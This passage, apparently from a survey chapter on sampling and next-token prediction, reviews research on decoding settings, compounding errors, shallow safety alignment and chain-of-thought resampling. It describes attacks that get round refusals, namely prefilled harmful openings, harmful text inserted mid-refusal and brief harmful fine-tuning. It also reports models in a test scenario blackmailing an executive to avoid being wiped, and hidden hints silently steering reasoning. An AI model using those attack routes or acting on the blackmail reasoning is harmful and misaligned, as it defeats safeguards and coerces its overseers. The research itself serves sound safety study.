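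Greedy decoding produces the same text each time for a given prompt, apart from differences caused by rounding. One run is therefore enough to check whether a behavior occurs for that prompt under greedy decoding, but it is weak evidence about sampled runs, as Angell and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B showed.

### What decoding settings do to real models

High temperatures weaken refusals, though less than these extreme cases suggest. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmless. They recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten replies to each prompt at several temperatures, removing unlikely tokens to keep the text coherent. At temperature 2, 91.9% of the replies to previously refused prompts were still refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts, at least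 one of the ten replies was coherent and not a refusal.

If every reply had an independent 8.1% chance of losing the refusal, 57% of prompts would lose it at least once in ten replies. The measured share is lower, partly because some lost refusals were just incoherent text and probably also because the failures cluster on certain prompts. Such clustering fits Larsen's data, in which responses to requests about copyrighted material were by far the least stable, while refusals of requests about self-harm hardly varied.

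The beginning of the reply seems especially important. When Qwen2.5-7B refused a harmful prompt from one test set under greedy decoding, it nearly always began with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of the samples for refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. Howard and colleagues used this regularity to build a different decoder that first generates the start of a greedy reply. If the start looks like a refusal, the decoder completes the reply and returns it. Otherwise it discards the attempt and samples normally. This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% without changing any weights.

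A higher temperature doesn't always produce more harmful answers. Across the four models Larsen tested, full compliance with harmful requests was least common (3.0%) at temperature 1, the highest setting. Larsen suspects that some of the replies were too incoherent to count as help. A simpler reason to expect mixed results is that raising the temperature shifts probability away from the most probable tokens, whether or not they lead to harmful text. If B had a probability of 0.6 in the four-text example, greedy decoding would produce the undesired act every time, and sampling would produce it less often.

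*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that greedy evaluation systematically underestimates the risk of rare harmful outputs, and that developers should aim for a stable distribution of outputs instead of identical ones. The first point is convincing for requests that a model usually refuses, but a greedy run can overstate the rate of harmful outputs for requests the model usually answers.

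*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that all the open reasoning models tested sometimes got stuck repeating the same text at low temperatures. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), OpenThinker3-1.5B did so in 30% of its responses to competition mathematics problems, while the model whose outputs it was trained on rarely did.

On short tasks with one right answer, temperature may hardly affect accuracy. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) tested three models on 240 small arithmetic problems. Mixtral-8x7B got 30.4% right with greedy decoding and 30.3% at temperature 1, and a small Qwen model was similarly stable. OLMoE-7B fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Grover attributes the difference to OLMoE-7B's lack of instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because only one model lacked this training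 and its scores were very low.

Some errors lie in the next-token function, and no ordinary decoding setting removes them. Arabi and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B to toss a biased coin that should come up heads with probability 0.005. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678, although it could usually describe the properties of such distributions correctly when asked. A model's correct description of a distribution is therefore poor evidence that its outputs follow it. Across their tests, the best method without training removed only 19% of the error. Training on the task lowered this coin's probability of heads to 0.041.

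### Do errors compound?

A well-known argument uses the chain rule to predict that language models must fail on long texts. If each token has a probability ε of being wrong, a text of n tokens is entirely correct with a probability of only

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.01 and n = 200, that is 13%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this form of the argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who concluded in 2023 that such models were "exponentially diverging and doomed".

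People usually state the argument with independent errors, but the simple formula doesn't require independence. By the chain rule, the probability of an error-free text is the product of (1 − εₜ) over all steps, where εₜ is the chance of an error at step t if there has been none so far. The simple formula follows whenever εₜ is the same at every step.

The formula also treats any error as final. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by requiring a measure of distance under which additional tokens never bring two texts closer together, so later tokens can't undo an error. The assumption is reasonable for copying out a long number, where one wrong digit spoils the result. But an essay or a proof has many acceptable versions, and a model can correct a mistake later in the text.

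Even a modest ability to recover from errors changes this result. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.01 at each token and, once off track, recovers with probability 0.2 per token. Its chance of being off track then levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2), or about 5%, however long the text becomes. The probability that it has never gone off track still falls to 13% after 200 tokens, but the text can now end up right despite earlier errors.

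Arbuzov and colleagues also reject the equal error rates. They argue that only some 5 to 10% of tokens are "key" tokens that depend on distant context, and that errors on the others become rarer as the context grows. With k key tokens among n, the probability of success is roughly

(1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If k grows slowly, reliability falls much more slowly than the simple formula predicts. But their evidence is indirect. The 5 to 10% figure comes largely from studies of which tokens need distant context or change a model's decision, and nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one task. They describe the work as a synthesis.

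On repetitive tasks, performance can be worse than the formula predicts. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one or adding long numbers. The models had no tools, and only a completely correct answer counted. Accuracy was near 100% on short problems but collapsed around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps. The researchers ruled out a constant, independent error rate for all 19 combinations of model and task.

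In these tests, a longer output also meant a longer problem, and the length of the input alone could have made every step harder, so the results don't establish that early mistakes cause later ones. Hou and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Even so, the simple formula is too pessimistic where a model can repair its errors and too optimistic where long tasks make each step less reliable.

### How small differences add up over a text

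A better tool for comparing whole distributions is the chain rule for KL divergence, the measure of mismatch between two distributions that came up in connection with samplers and trainers. If P and Q are two language models, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ) ]

where E is the average over beginnings x₁ … xₜ₋₁ drawn from P. In words, the divergence between the models' whole texts is the sum of the average divergences between their next-token distributions. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses this structure for measurement: it samples texts from one model, computes the exact divergence at each step and adds up the results.

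The total divergence grows in proportion to the length of the text. A mismatch of 0.0008 nats per token, the figure reported for one ordinary sampler, comes to 0.8 nats over 1,000 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in any behavior's probability between the two distributions to √(0.8 / 2), or about 63 percentage points. For ten tokens the limit is about 6 points. These are worst cases, and much of the divergence may affect only the wording, as rounding mostly did in Xin and colleagues' tests.

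The divergence can also be small when the difference in behavior is serious. Suppose Q behaves exactly like P in 99.9% of runs and does something disastrous, which P never does, in the remaining 0.1%. The divergence KL(P ‖ Q) over the whole text is then only about 0.001 nats, because the formula averages over texts from P and so gives almost no weight to a rare behavior that only Q produces. The reverse divergence, KL(Q ‖ P), would be infinite.

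### Failing to carry out a plan and failing to learn one

Even a correct version of the compounding argument would apply only to the sampling loop. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the argument assumes the model almost always predicts the next token correctly when given a correct beginning. Such a model may have learned a good plan and only make errors while carrying it out. Software that checks for errors, goes back and tries again could then recover the plan.

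"The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction" is more concerned with a predictor that training has left inaccurate, since checking cannot recover a plan that the model never learned. In the paper's path-finding puzzle, teacher forcing lets the model get every step but the first by looking up the one connection that leads onward. The paper calls this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the first step can still teach it to find the goal, and that step is very hard to learn alone because the model gets no credit for a partly correct method.

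To test this explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan placed trained models on a randomly chosen path, which usually didn't lead to the goal. The models followed it to the end almost every time, except on graphs with so many paths that training was difficult. But they did no better than guessing when choosing the first step. With five paths, their success rate would be about 20%. Longer paths wouldn't lower this rate through compounding errors, because the later steps are easy.

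Two changes to the training support the diagnosis. When the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, each step had only one possible predecessor, and even models without any earlier training learned the task. The second change replaced the correct path in the input with a meaningless placeholder, which removed the shortcut. Most models then couldn't learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to solve new puzzles too. The networks could therefore represent a solution that they hadn't learned under ordinary teacher forcing.

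### Foresight in a next-token distribution

The chain rule also gives next-token distributions from the probabilities of whole texts. In principle, one could compute them by adding up the probabilities of the texts that begin with each token. A model that outputs one token at a time can therefore represent any distribution over texts, including one that favors texts for how they end.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, make this precise. An energy-based model gives each complete text a score R and assigns it a probability proportional to exp(R). The score can reflect anything about the text, including its last word. Blondel and colleagues prove that every such model corresponds to exactly one next-token model with the same distribution over texts, and the reverse. If the overall score is a sum of scores r for the individual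 tokens, the matching logit q for a token y after a context s is

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

Here s + y is the context with y added, and V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q) over all tokens that could come next. For the token that ends the text, q has no V term. The other values of q each contain their own V, so V sums up everything that could still follow.

In the four-text example, a next-token model can reproduce the sharpened texts exactly if it starts with A 43% of the time and B 57% of the time, then continues as before. For A, exp(r) is 0.36 and exp(V) is 1/3, and their product is the weight of 0.12 from the earlier calculation. The corresponding weight for B is 0.16. V is the logarithm of Ji and colleagues' correction factor ζ. The starting probabilities of A and B already reflect how the texts continue, although the decoder uses only one distribution at a time.

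The same mathematics describes a common form of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward complete replies but penalize the model for moving too far from its original distribution. If both terms have equal weight, the ideal distribution is found by multiplying each text's original probability by exp(reward) and rescaling. Suppose the undesired act gets a reward of −2 and every other text gets 0. The act's weight falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × e⁻² ≈ 0.054, and its probability becomes 0.054 / 0.654, or about 8%. No finite penalty would bring it to zero. The probability of the first token B also drops from 40% to 8%, even though the developer scored only complete texts.

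Converting a next-token model into a whole-text model takes a number of operations proportional to the text's length, while explicitly converting in the other direction takes exponentially many. A real network therefore can't calculate V by listing every possible continuation, and has to estimate it from the preceding text using what it learned in training. Blondel and colleagues prove that if every logit is within δ of its ideal value, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most 2Tδ for texts of up to T tokens. For example, an error of 0.01 in the logits allows a divergence of up to 2 nats over 100 tokens. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will achieve such accuracy, and their experiments used tiny models for which they could still compute the full sum.

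In reply to Bachmann and Nagarajan, Blondel and colleagues argue that a model at the minimum of the teacher-forcing loss does look ahead, so the trouble must lie in reaching that minimum. The two positions are fairly close, since Bachmann and Nagarajan also accept that a next-token model can represent any distribution. They object to what training finds. Their models fit up to 200,000 training puzzles perfectly and still guessed on new ones, whereas Blondel and colleagues' theorem concerns the minimum loss over the whole distribution of puzzles.

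## How sampled text steers the rest of a run

A forward pass receives a list of tokens with no record of where they came from. It processes an unlikely token drawn by the decoder, or a word that a programmer wrote into the model's reply, the same way as a likely token. Every later prediction depends on these tokens, so rounding noise at a few near-ties between candidate tokens was enough to produce 80 different completions of the Feynman prompt.

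One sampled token can greatly change the likely course of a reply. Suppose 90% of a toy model's replies to a harmful request are refusals and 10% are answers, and "Sure" opens one in 1,000 of the refusals and half of the answers. A reply then opens with "Sure" with probability 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509, and 0.05 of that comes from answers. Once "Sure" is in the context, the probability that the reply is an answer rises from 10% to 0.05 / 0.0509, or 98%. The token is evidence about which kind of reply this is. If a model predicts such replies well, its predictions have to reflect that evidence, whether or not anything inside the network corresponds to the two kinds.

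If the reply opens with any other token, the probability of an answer falls from 10% to 5.3%. Weighted by how often they occur, the two cases average 10% again. This holds for any behavior:

P(behavior | text so far) = Σ P(x | text so far) · P(behavior | text so far, x)

where the sum runs over every possible next token x. The tokens a model samples decide which way a particular run goes, but on average they leave the behavior's probability where it was. Text from outside is under no such constraint. A person who starts every reply with "Sure" raises the toy model's rate of harmful answers from 10% to 98%. Many experiments on this feedback insert text, so their results don't translate directly into how often a model goes wrong by itself.

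### Safety training that acts on the first few tokens

In real models, the opening of a reply has a similar influence. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls it shallow safety alignment when safety training changes a model's next-token distributions mainly for the first few tokens of its reply. The paper compares the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training, with their chat versions.

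The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues began the base models' replies with openings like these and let the models continue. The table gives the share of replies that were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
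| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the chat models gave harmful replies to 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the instructions. Giving the base models the first two to five words of a refusal therefore achieved most of the reduction in harmful replies that safety training achieves on this test, since these models could already continue a refusal but rarely started one.

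Qi and colleagues studied what safety training had changed by comparing the chat and base models' next-token distributions at every position in a harmful answer to each instruction. The KL divergence between the two was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once the context contained the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the rest much as the base model did.

Small divergences can add up over a whole text, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that safety training had no effect on the later tokens. Qi and colleagues got better evidence by supplying the beginning of a harmful answer and letting the chat models continue it. The rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied beginning grew longer.

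They trace this to a gap in the training data. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the beginning of the reply, and nobody writes a reply that gives half of a dangerous recipe and then declines. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill the gap, because it scores replies the model generates. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it almost never receives a penalty there.

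Shallow alignment would help explain why random sampling weakens refusals. Howard and colleagues found that refusals under greedy decoding nearly always start with the same few words, and a sampled reply that starts differently continues from a context that safety training has hardly touched. Shallow alignment would also explain why further training can remove refusals so quickly. Six update steps on harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the distributions for the first few tokens changed the most.

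Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. The 50% figure covers only replies that somebody else began. When the chat models wrote their own openings, they almost always refused.

### Why later tokens change so little

Safety training usually includes whole refusals, so the concentration on their first words needs an explanation. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive one from what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of next-token prediction to continue a text in the way it has begun. In their formal definition, a base model has this property on a set of texts if, for any small number ε, there is a position t_c in each text after which

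p(next token | text so far) > 1 − ε

In other words, the model becomes almost certain of every later token. The training loss for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and its derivative with respect to the token's own logit is −(1 − p). If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, training pushes its logit up with a gradient of magnitude 0.98. If the model gives a later word a probability of 0.99, the magnitude is 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under the definition and some smoothness conditions, two common training methods change the later distributions very little if the update steps are small enough.

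Lyu and colleagues also measured next-token probabilities on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. In two Llama base models, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions for both kinds of response, then leveled off around 0.5. They therefore call this evidence for a soft version of the property, and point out that many equivalent wordings share the remaining probability. However, training on a written example rewards the exact word, and at p = 0.5 training still pushes toward it with half the maximum force. The measurements support a milder concentration than the theorem describes. The gap in the training data that Qi and colleagues identified may matter at least as much.

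If consistency is the cause, harmful text later in a reply should have the same effect as harmful text at the start. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short piece of harmful text partway through refusals and had two chat models continue them. More than 75% of the continuations were harmful. Teaching a model to keep refusing for longer would therefore solve only part of the problem.

One experiment compared three kinds of further training for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first used ordinary refusals. The second, proposed by Qi and colleagues, taught the model to refuse after a harmful opening. The third inserted harmful text at 32 random points in a refusal, picked the point where the model was most likely to continue it, and trained the model to return to the refusal from there. The results cover inserted passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

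| Further training | Harmful replies, text inserted at the start | Harmful replies, text inserted at a random point |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Refusing after a harmful opening | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Returning to the refusal from any point | 7–21% | 3–6% |

The tendency to continue whatever has begun is thus learned, and different weights can weaken it. A next-token predictor can equally learn to break off. The third method had an advantage because it trained on the same kind of intrusion as the test, but it also helped against four other kinds of attack. The largest drop in the share of harmful replies was from 34.5% to 2.5%.

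### Mistakes in the history

The same feedback can affect accuracy. Hou and colleagues found that models' error rates rise on long repetitive tasks but could not tell whether early mistakes cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting the earlier text in the model's context.

The task requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn, it receives one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number, even if the total was already wrong, so an earlier mistake doesn't automatically make later turns incorrect. The main test covered seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, and all but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best of the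 seven had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

A longer context might be harder for a model to handle, whatever it contains. To separate the effects of length and content, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Wrong totals in the transcript are evidence that the next total will be wrong too, and accuracy fell further as their share rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning.

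Larger models handled long histories better, but they didn't handle errors in those histories better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but all three did worse as errors in the history increased. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, while deleting the earlier turns reduced it.

By contrast, Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before each answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the text. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts mostly fresh, and the reasoning they inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers. The experiment doesn't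 distinguish between these explanations.

Because Sinha and colleagues planted the errors, their results show that mistakes in the context reduce accuracy. How much this contributes to the decline in an ordinary run depends on how many mistakes the model makes on its own. They also found self-conditioning in three more realistic tests of AI agents, and they caution that task-specific training might change the effect.

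### Where conversations between copies end up

When developers connect two copies of a model, each copy's output becomes the other's input, and nobody else changes the subject. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described such conversations, started with open prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji (one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji) or near-empty messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation.

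Anthropic called this end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it had not trained the model to produce it. In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state or region that many different starting points lead to. The same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, including some in which the model was given a harmful role. But when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual part began. Whether they reach the end state therefore depends on the software that keeps the loop going as well as on the weights.

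One explanation, from Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, is that a bias too slight to notice in one reply grows when each reply builds on the last. If every message made a theme 10% more prominent, 30 messages would make it about 17 times as prominent. This is a conjecture, but it fits the fact that different models end up in different states. The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports 30-turn conversations between copies of the same model, in which each model reached roughly the same end state from all five open-ended starting prompts. In one conversation, the copies ended up repeating two lines about how grades at one gym don't carry over to another.

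Debates on set topics produce a related pattern. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate each of 20 controversial proposals for 20 turns. They converted each message into a vector representing its content and style, then subtracted the average vector for its topic. Debates by different models started in the same region, then drifted toward a different region for each model. The same happened when both copies had neutral roles, and repeated debates with new random seeds ended in similar places.

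Ko and Geiping's separation score is weaker evidence than these repetitions. The score is the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own end points. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but two models with the same distribution of end points would score about 2. Four of the eight models with a reported score were below 2, and only Gemini Flash, at 4.08, was far above it. The models may well have characteristic end states, but many of these probably overlap across models.

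When Ko and Geiping paired different models, Claude Haiku drew its partners strongly toward its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano adapted easily to its partners. An agent's behavior in a group can therefore depend on which other models' text enters its context.

The most recent replication tested models beyond Anthropic's. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between copies of six models from six companies, and several of the models reached the spiritual bliss state. They then placed finished conversations in the context before asking survey questions and making harmful requests. The conversations shifted the models' stated beliefs about the world and increased the share of safe responses, with the largest increase when the conversation had ended in spiritual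 bliss. So a long passage of a model's own text can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them.

### Following the probabilities through a run

End states show where runs finish, but not when a particular run turned in that direction. To find that out, researchers use resampling: they cut a run at some point and generate many new continuations from there. Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, apply the idea to chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. After k tokens of reasoning, the probability of each final answer a is

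pₖ(a) = P(answer a | question, first k tokens of reasoning)

The answer-distribution trajectory is the sequence p₀, p₁, … up to the end of the reasoning. It was estimated by generating 16 continuations every 16 tokens, for sixteen open models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. In one run, the most probable answer was 12 at first and then 18.

These changes are not visible in the final answer. A correct run may have favored the right answer throughout, found it late, or moved away from it for a while before returning. A wrong run may never have favored the right answer, or may have favored it and then reasoned its way to a different one. Models with similar accuracy differed considerably in how often each of these patterns occurred. Higher temperatures generally broadened the distribution over answers and delayed the point at which one answer became and remained the most likely.

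All seven measures showed more variation in the histories within a single model and question set than between models or between question sets. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues conclude that a model has no single characteristic way of reaching answers on a given set. But they followed only one run per question, so this variation includes differences between easy and hard questions. It also includes estimation noise. With 16 continuations, a probability of 50% has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so some apparent changes in the leading answer must be due to sampling chance.

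For an exact trajectory, the averaging rule from the toy example applies at every step. If the correct answer has a 30% probability now, its probability after the next sentence will average 30% across the sentences the model might write. A jump to 80% in one run means other possible sentences would have lowered the probability.

### Which sentences lead to blackmail

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses resampling to find out which parts of a chain of thought affect what a model does. It adapts a scenario from Anthropic in which a model handles a company's email. The messages reveal that an executive named Kyle will wipe the model at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him.

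Macar and colleagues collected 20 runs that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models: a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each sentence of the reasoning, they generated 100 new continuations at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labeled the function of each sentence, such as assessing the situation, noticing leverage over Kyle, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

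To measure a sentence's importance, they cut the run just before it and let the model continue. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning and compared their outcomes with those of runs that contained the original:

importance(S) = KL( outcomes with S replaced ‖ outcomes with S present )

By this measure, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. But removing a sentence doesn't always remove its idea, because the model can return to the idea a few sentences later.

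Macar and colleagues therefore added a measure called resilience. After each cut, they found the sentence in the continuation closest in meaning to the one they had removed. If it was close enough, they cut again at that point and resampled, counting how many rounds the idea kept reappearing. A stricter measure of importance uses only continuations in which nothing similar ever reappears.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their strict importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which in a choice between two outcomes is roughly a shift from 50% to between 52% and 54%. With 100 continuations, a shift this small would be indistinguishable from noise for a single sentence, so the result is meaningful only for the category as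 a whole. Sentences that formulated a plan had higher strict importance. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival is mostly rationalization, and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage and planning how to use it.

They call this a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether current models act to preserve themselves. A goal could influence the network's internal activity without appearing in the text. In the one scenario they tested, writing about survival had almost no effect on how likely blackmail was. The experiment doesn't test whether the threat of a shutdown leads to blackmail, because the email about the 5 p.m. wipe stays in the context however many sentences the experimenters remove.

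Nobody could have discovered this by reading a single run, because a run shows only one outcome. In a typical transcript, the model declares that it must survive and then threatens Kyle, so readers naturally assume that the declaration caused the threat. Testing that assumption requires sampling enough continuations without the declaration to compare how often blackmail follows with and without it. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of thought with 50 sentences needs 5,000, so Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to studying behavior afterwards than to monitoring it live.

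### Sentences from the model and sentences from outside

Earlier studies often edited a chain of thought by hand to see whether the answer changed. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with on-policy text, meaning text that the model would plausibly produce at that point. They tried to discourage blackmail with sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, considered consequences, suggested an alternative, proposed a pause or questioned the plan. Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model or from a different run of the same model. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

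Sentences from outside the model changed the blackmail rate very little, whatever their source. On-policy sentences, which the model sampled itself, had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets. Sentences about self-preservation made almost no difference, whether or not they were on-policy.

Since a forward pass processes a token the same way whoever wrote it, the difference must come from the sentences themselves and how they fit the preceding text. An on-policy doubt responds to what the model has just written. In one run, the model had speculated that Kyle's lover might get hold of his passcode. After the on-policy sentence "However, that's speculative," it moved on to a different plan. A generic "But I'm not sure" at a similar point had no effect. The gap was modest in the first few words after the insertion, where 67% of on-policy sentences in the blackmail runs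 shifted the plan, against 62 to 65% of the others. The remaining difference must have emerged later, perhaps because models returned to the original plan more often after a sentence that didn't fit.

Mathematics was a partial exception. There, handwritten sentences shifted the immediate course of the reasoning more often than on-policy ones (65% versus 55%), and the model ignored the handwritten ones less often. Macar and colleagues suspect that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does.

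These weak effects are compatible with the results of Lyu and colleagues, who turned most refusals into harmful answers by inserting a short passage. Their passages began the harmful answer itself, so the models only had to continue it. A sentence of doubt, by contrast, leaves the next step open, and reasoning models are practiced at raising a doubt and then dismissing it. The two studies also used different models, so they don't give a general rule for how strongly inserted text steers a run. They do show that a weak response to one handwritten sentence is poor evidence that the chain of thought doesn't influence the outcome.

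### Influences that the text never mentions

Something a chain of thought leaves out can also shape it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favors answer B. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the hinted answer's share by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

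Macar and colleagues then gave the model the question without the hint, supplied the first sentence of the chosen chain of thought, and generated 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of hinted answers rose as they supplied more of the reasoning, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less often when it had seen the hint. They call this "nudged reasoning": the hint slightly biases many small choices, and the resulting text continues to bias the model after the hint is removed.

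Part of the rise was inevitable, because the researchers had selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer. Any chain of thought that ends in an answer will make that answer more probable by its last sentences, with or without a hint. Comparing these runs with unhinted runs that reached the same wrong answer would show how much the hint added. The gradualness of the rise is more informative. One decisive false step would have produced a jump, so a reader looking for a single dishonest sentence in such a run would probably not find one.

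In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. Each resume appeared with names suggesting different genders and ethnicities but was otherwise unchanged. Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains of thought for each resume and name, and then one new continuation from every sentence. The sentence "But the question is whether to interview" raised the chance of an interview for all eight resumes. Sentences that were more common with names typical of Black women than with those of White men also tended to favor an interview, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an estimated 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision. Each chain of thought could pass for an impartial assessment, and the bias is visible only in how often certain sentences occur across hundreds of them.

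### What a fresh start could have done

Resampling can mislead when researchers compare different points in a run. Suppose a model solves a problem in none of four attempts when it continues from token 500, and in all four when it continues from token 2,000. This looks like a breakthrough in between. But if each continuation may use only 1,000 more tokens, the later one may succeed merely because less work remains. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, adds the missing comparison, a fresh start with the same total number of tokens:

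advantage(t) = success rate when continuing from token t with B more tokens − success rate of a fresh start with t + B tokens

Bulut applied this to 89 competition mathematics problems and two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, for a total of 178 problem-model pairs. A pair counted as having a beginning of special value if at least 75% of the continuations succeeded, the advantage was at least 50 percentage points, and a fresh start with 4,096 tokens didn't reliably solve the problem. Only one pair met all three conditions.

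In 84 pairs, the model never solved the problem reliably, and in another 43, it succeeded from the first 16 tokens or fewer. That leaves 51 pairs in which a valuable beginning could have appeared partway through.

A fresh start with t + B tokens amounts to writing a new beginning of t tokens and continuing for B more. By the averaging rule, the advantage of continuing from an existing beginning, averaged over all the beginnings a model might write, is about zero, apart from complications such as runs that end early. One beginning can be much better than a fresh start only if others are worse. Bulut's count therefore shows how seldom the one run recorded for each pair was going much better than the model's typical run.

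In nine comparisons with equal token budgets, continuing the existing run beat starting over every time, with a median advantage of 31 percentage points. The comparisons came from a group of 13 problems that Bulut had selected because long beginnings reliably led to success, so an advantage was to be expected. With the largest budget tested, fresh starts reached the 75% threshold on 11 of the 13. Bulut concludes that earlier reasoning mostly reduces the tokens needed to reach a solution and rarely makes an otherwise unreachable one possible. The chain rule supports this for text that the model itself has written, because a fresh start always has some probability of producing the same beginning, though the number of tokens needed can still determine whether a solution appears in practice.

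This criticism applies only partly to *Thought Branches*. When Macar and colleagues replaced a sentence, they compared continuations from the same point in the run, with about the same amount of work left. The criticism applies more to answer-distribution trajectories, which compare early points with late ones. The runs that Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues studied also had a 600-token limit, so some of the movement toward an answer may reflect reasoning that finally fit within that limit.

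Bulut also questions reports that the network's internal activity after only a few tokens predicts whether a run will succeed. The usual score is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. If most comparisons are between runs on different problems, a predictor can score well just by recognizing which problems are easy. Bulut scored 0.873 on 192,315 runs of DeepSeek-R1 using only the success of other attempts at the same problem to rank each run.

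Bulut then rebuilt one of the published predictors, which reads the network's activity after four tokens. It scored 0.849 when comparing attempts at different problems, but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. A later check did find some information about individual attempts, mostly in three of 22 problems. In two of those, the failed runs were much shorter than the successful ones, as if the model had answered without reasoning. The first few tokens can determine what follows in refusals, but in these mathematics runs they were almost no help in predicting how an attempt would end.

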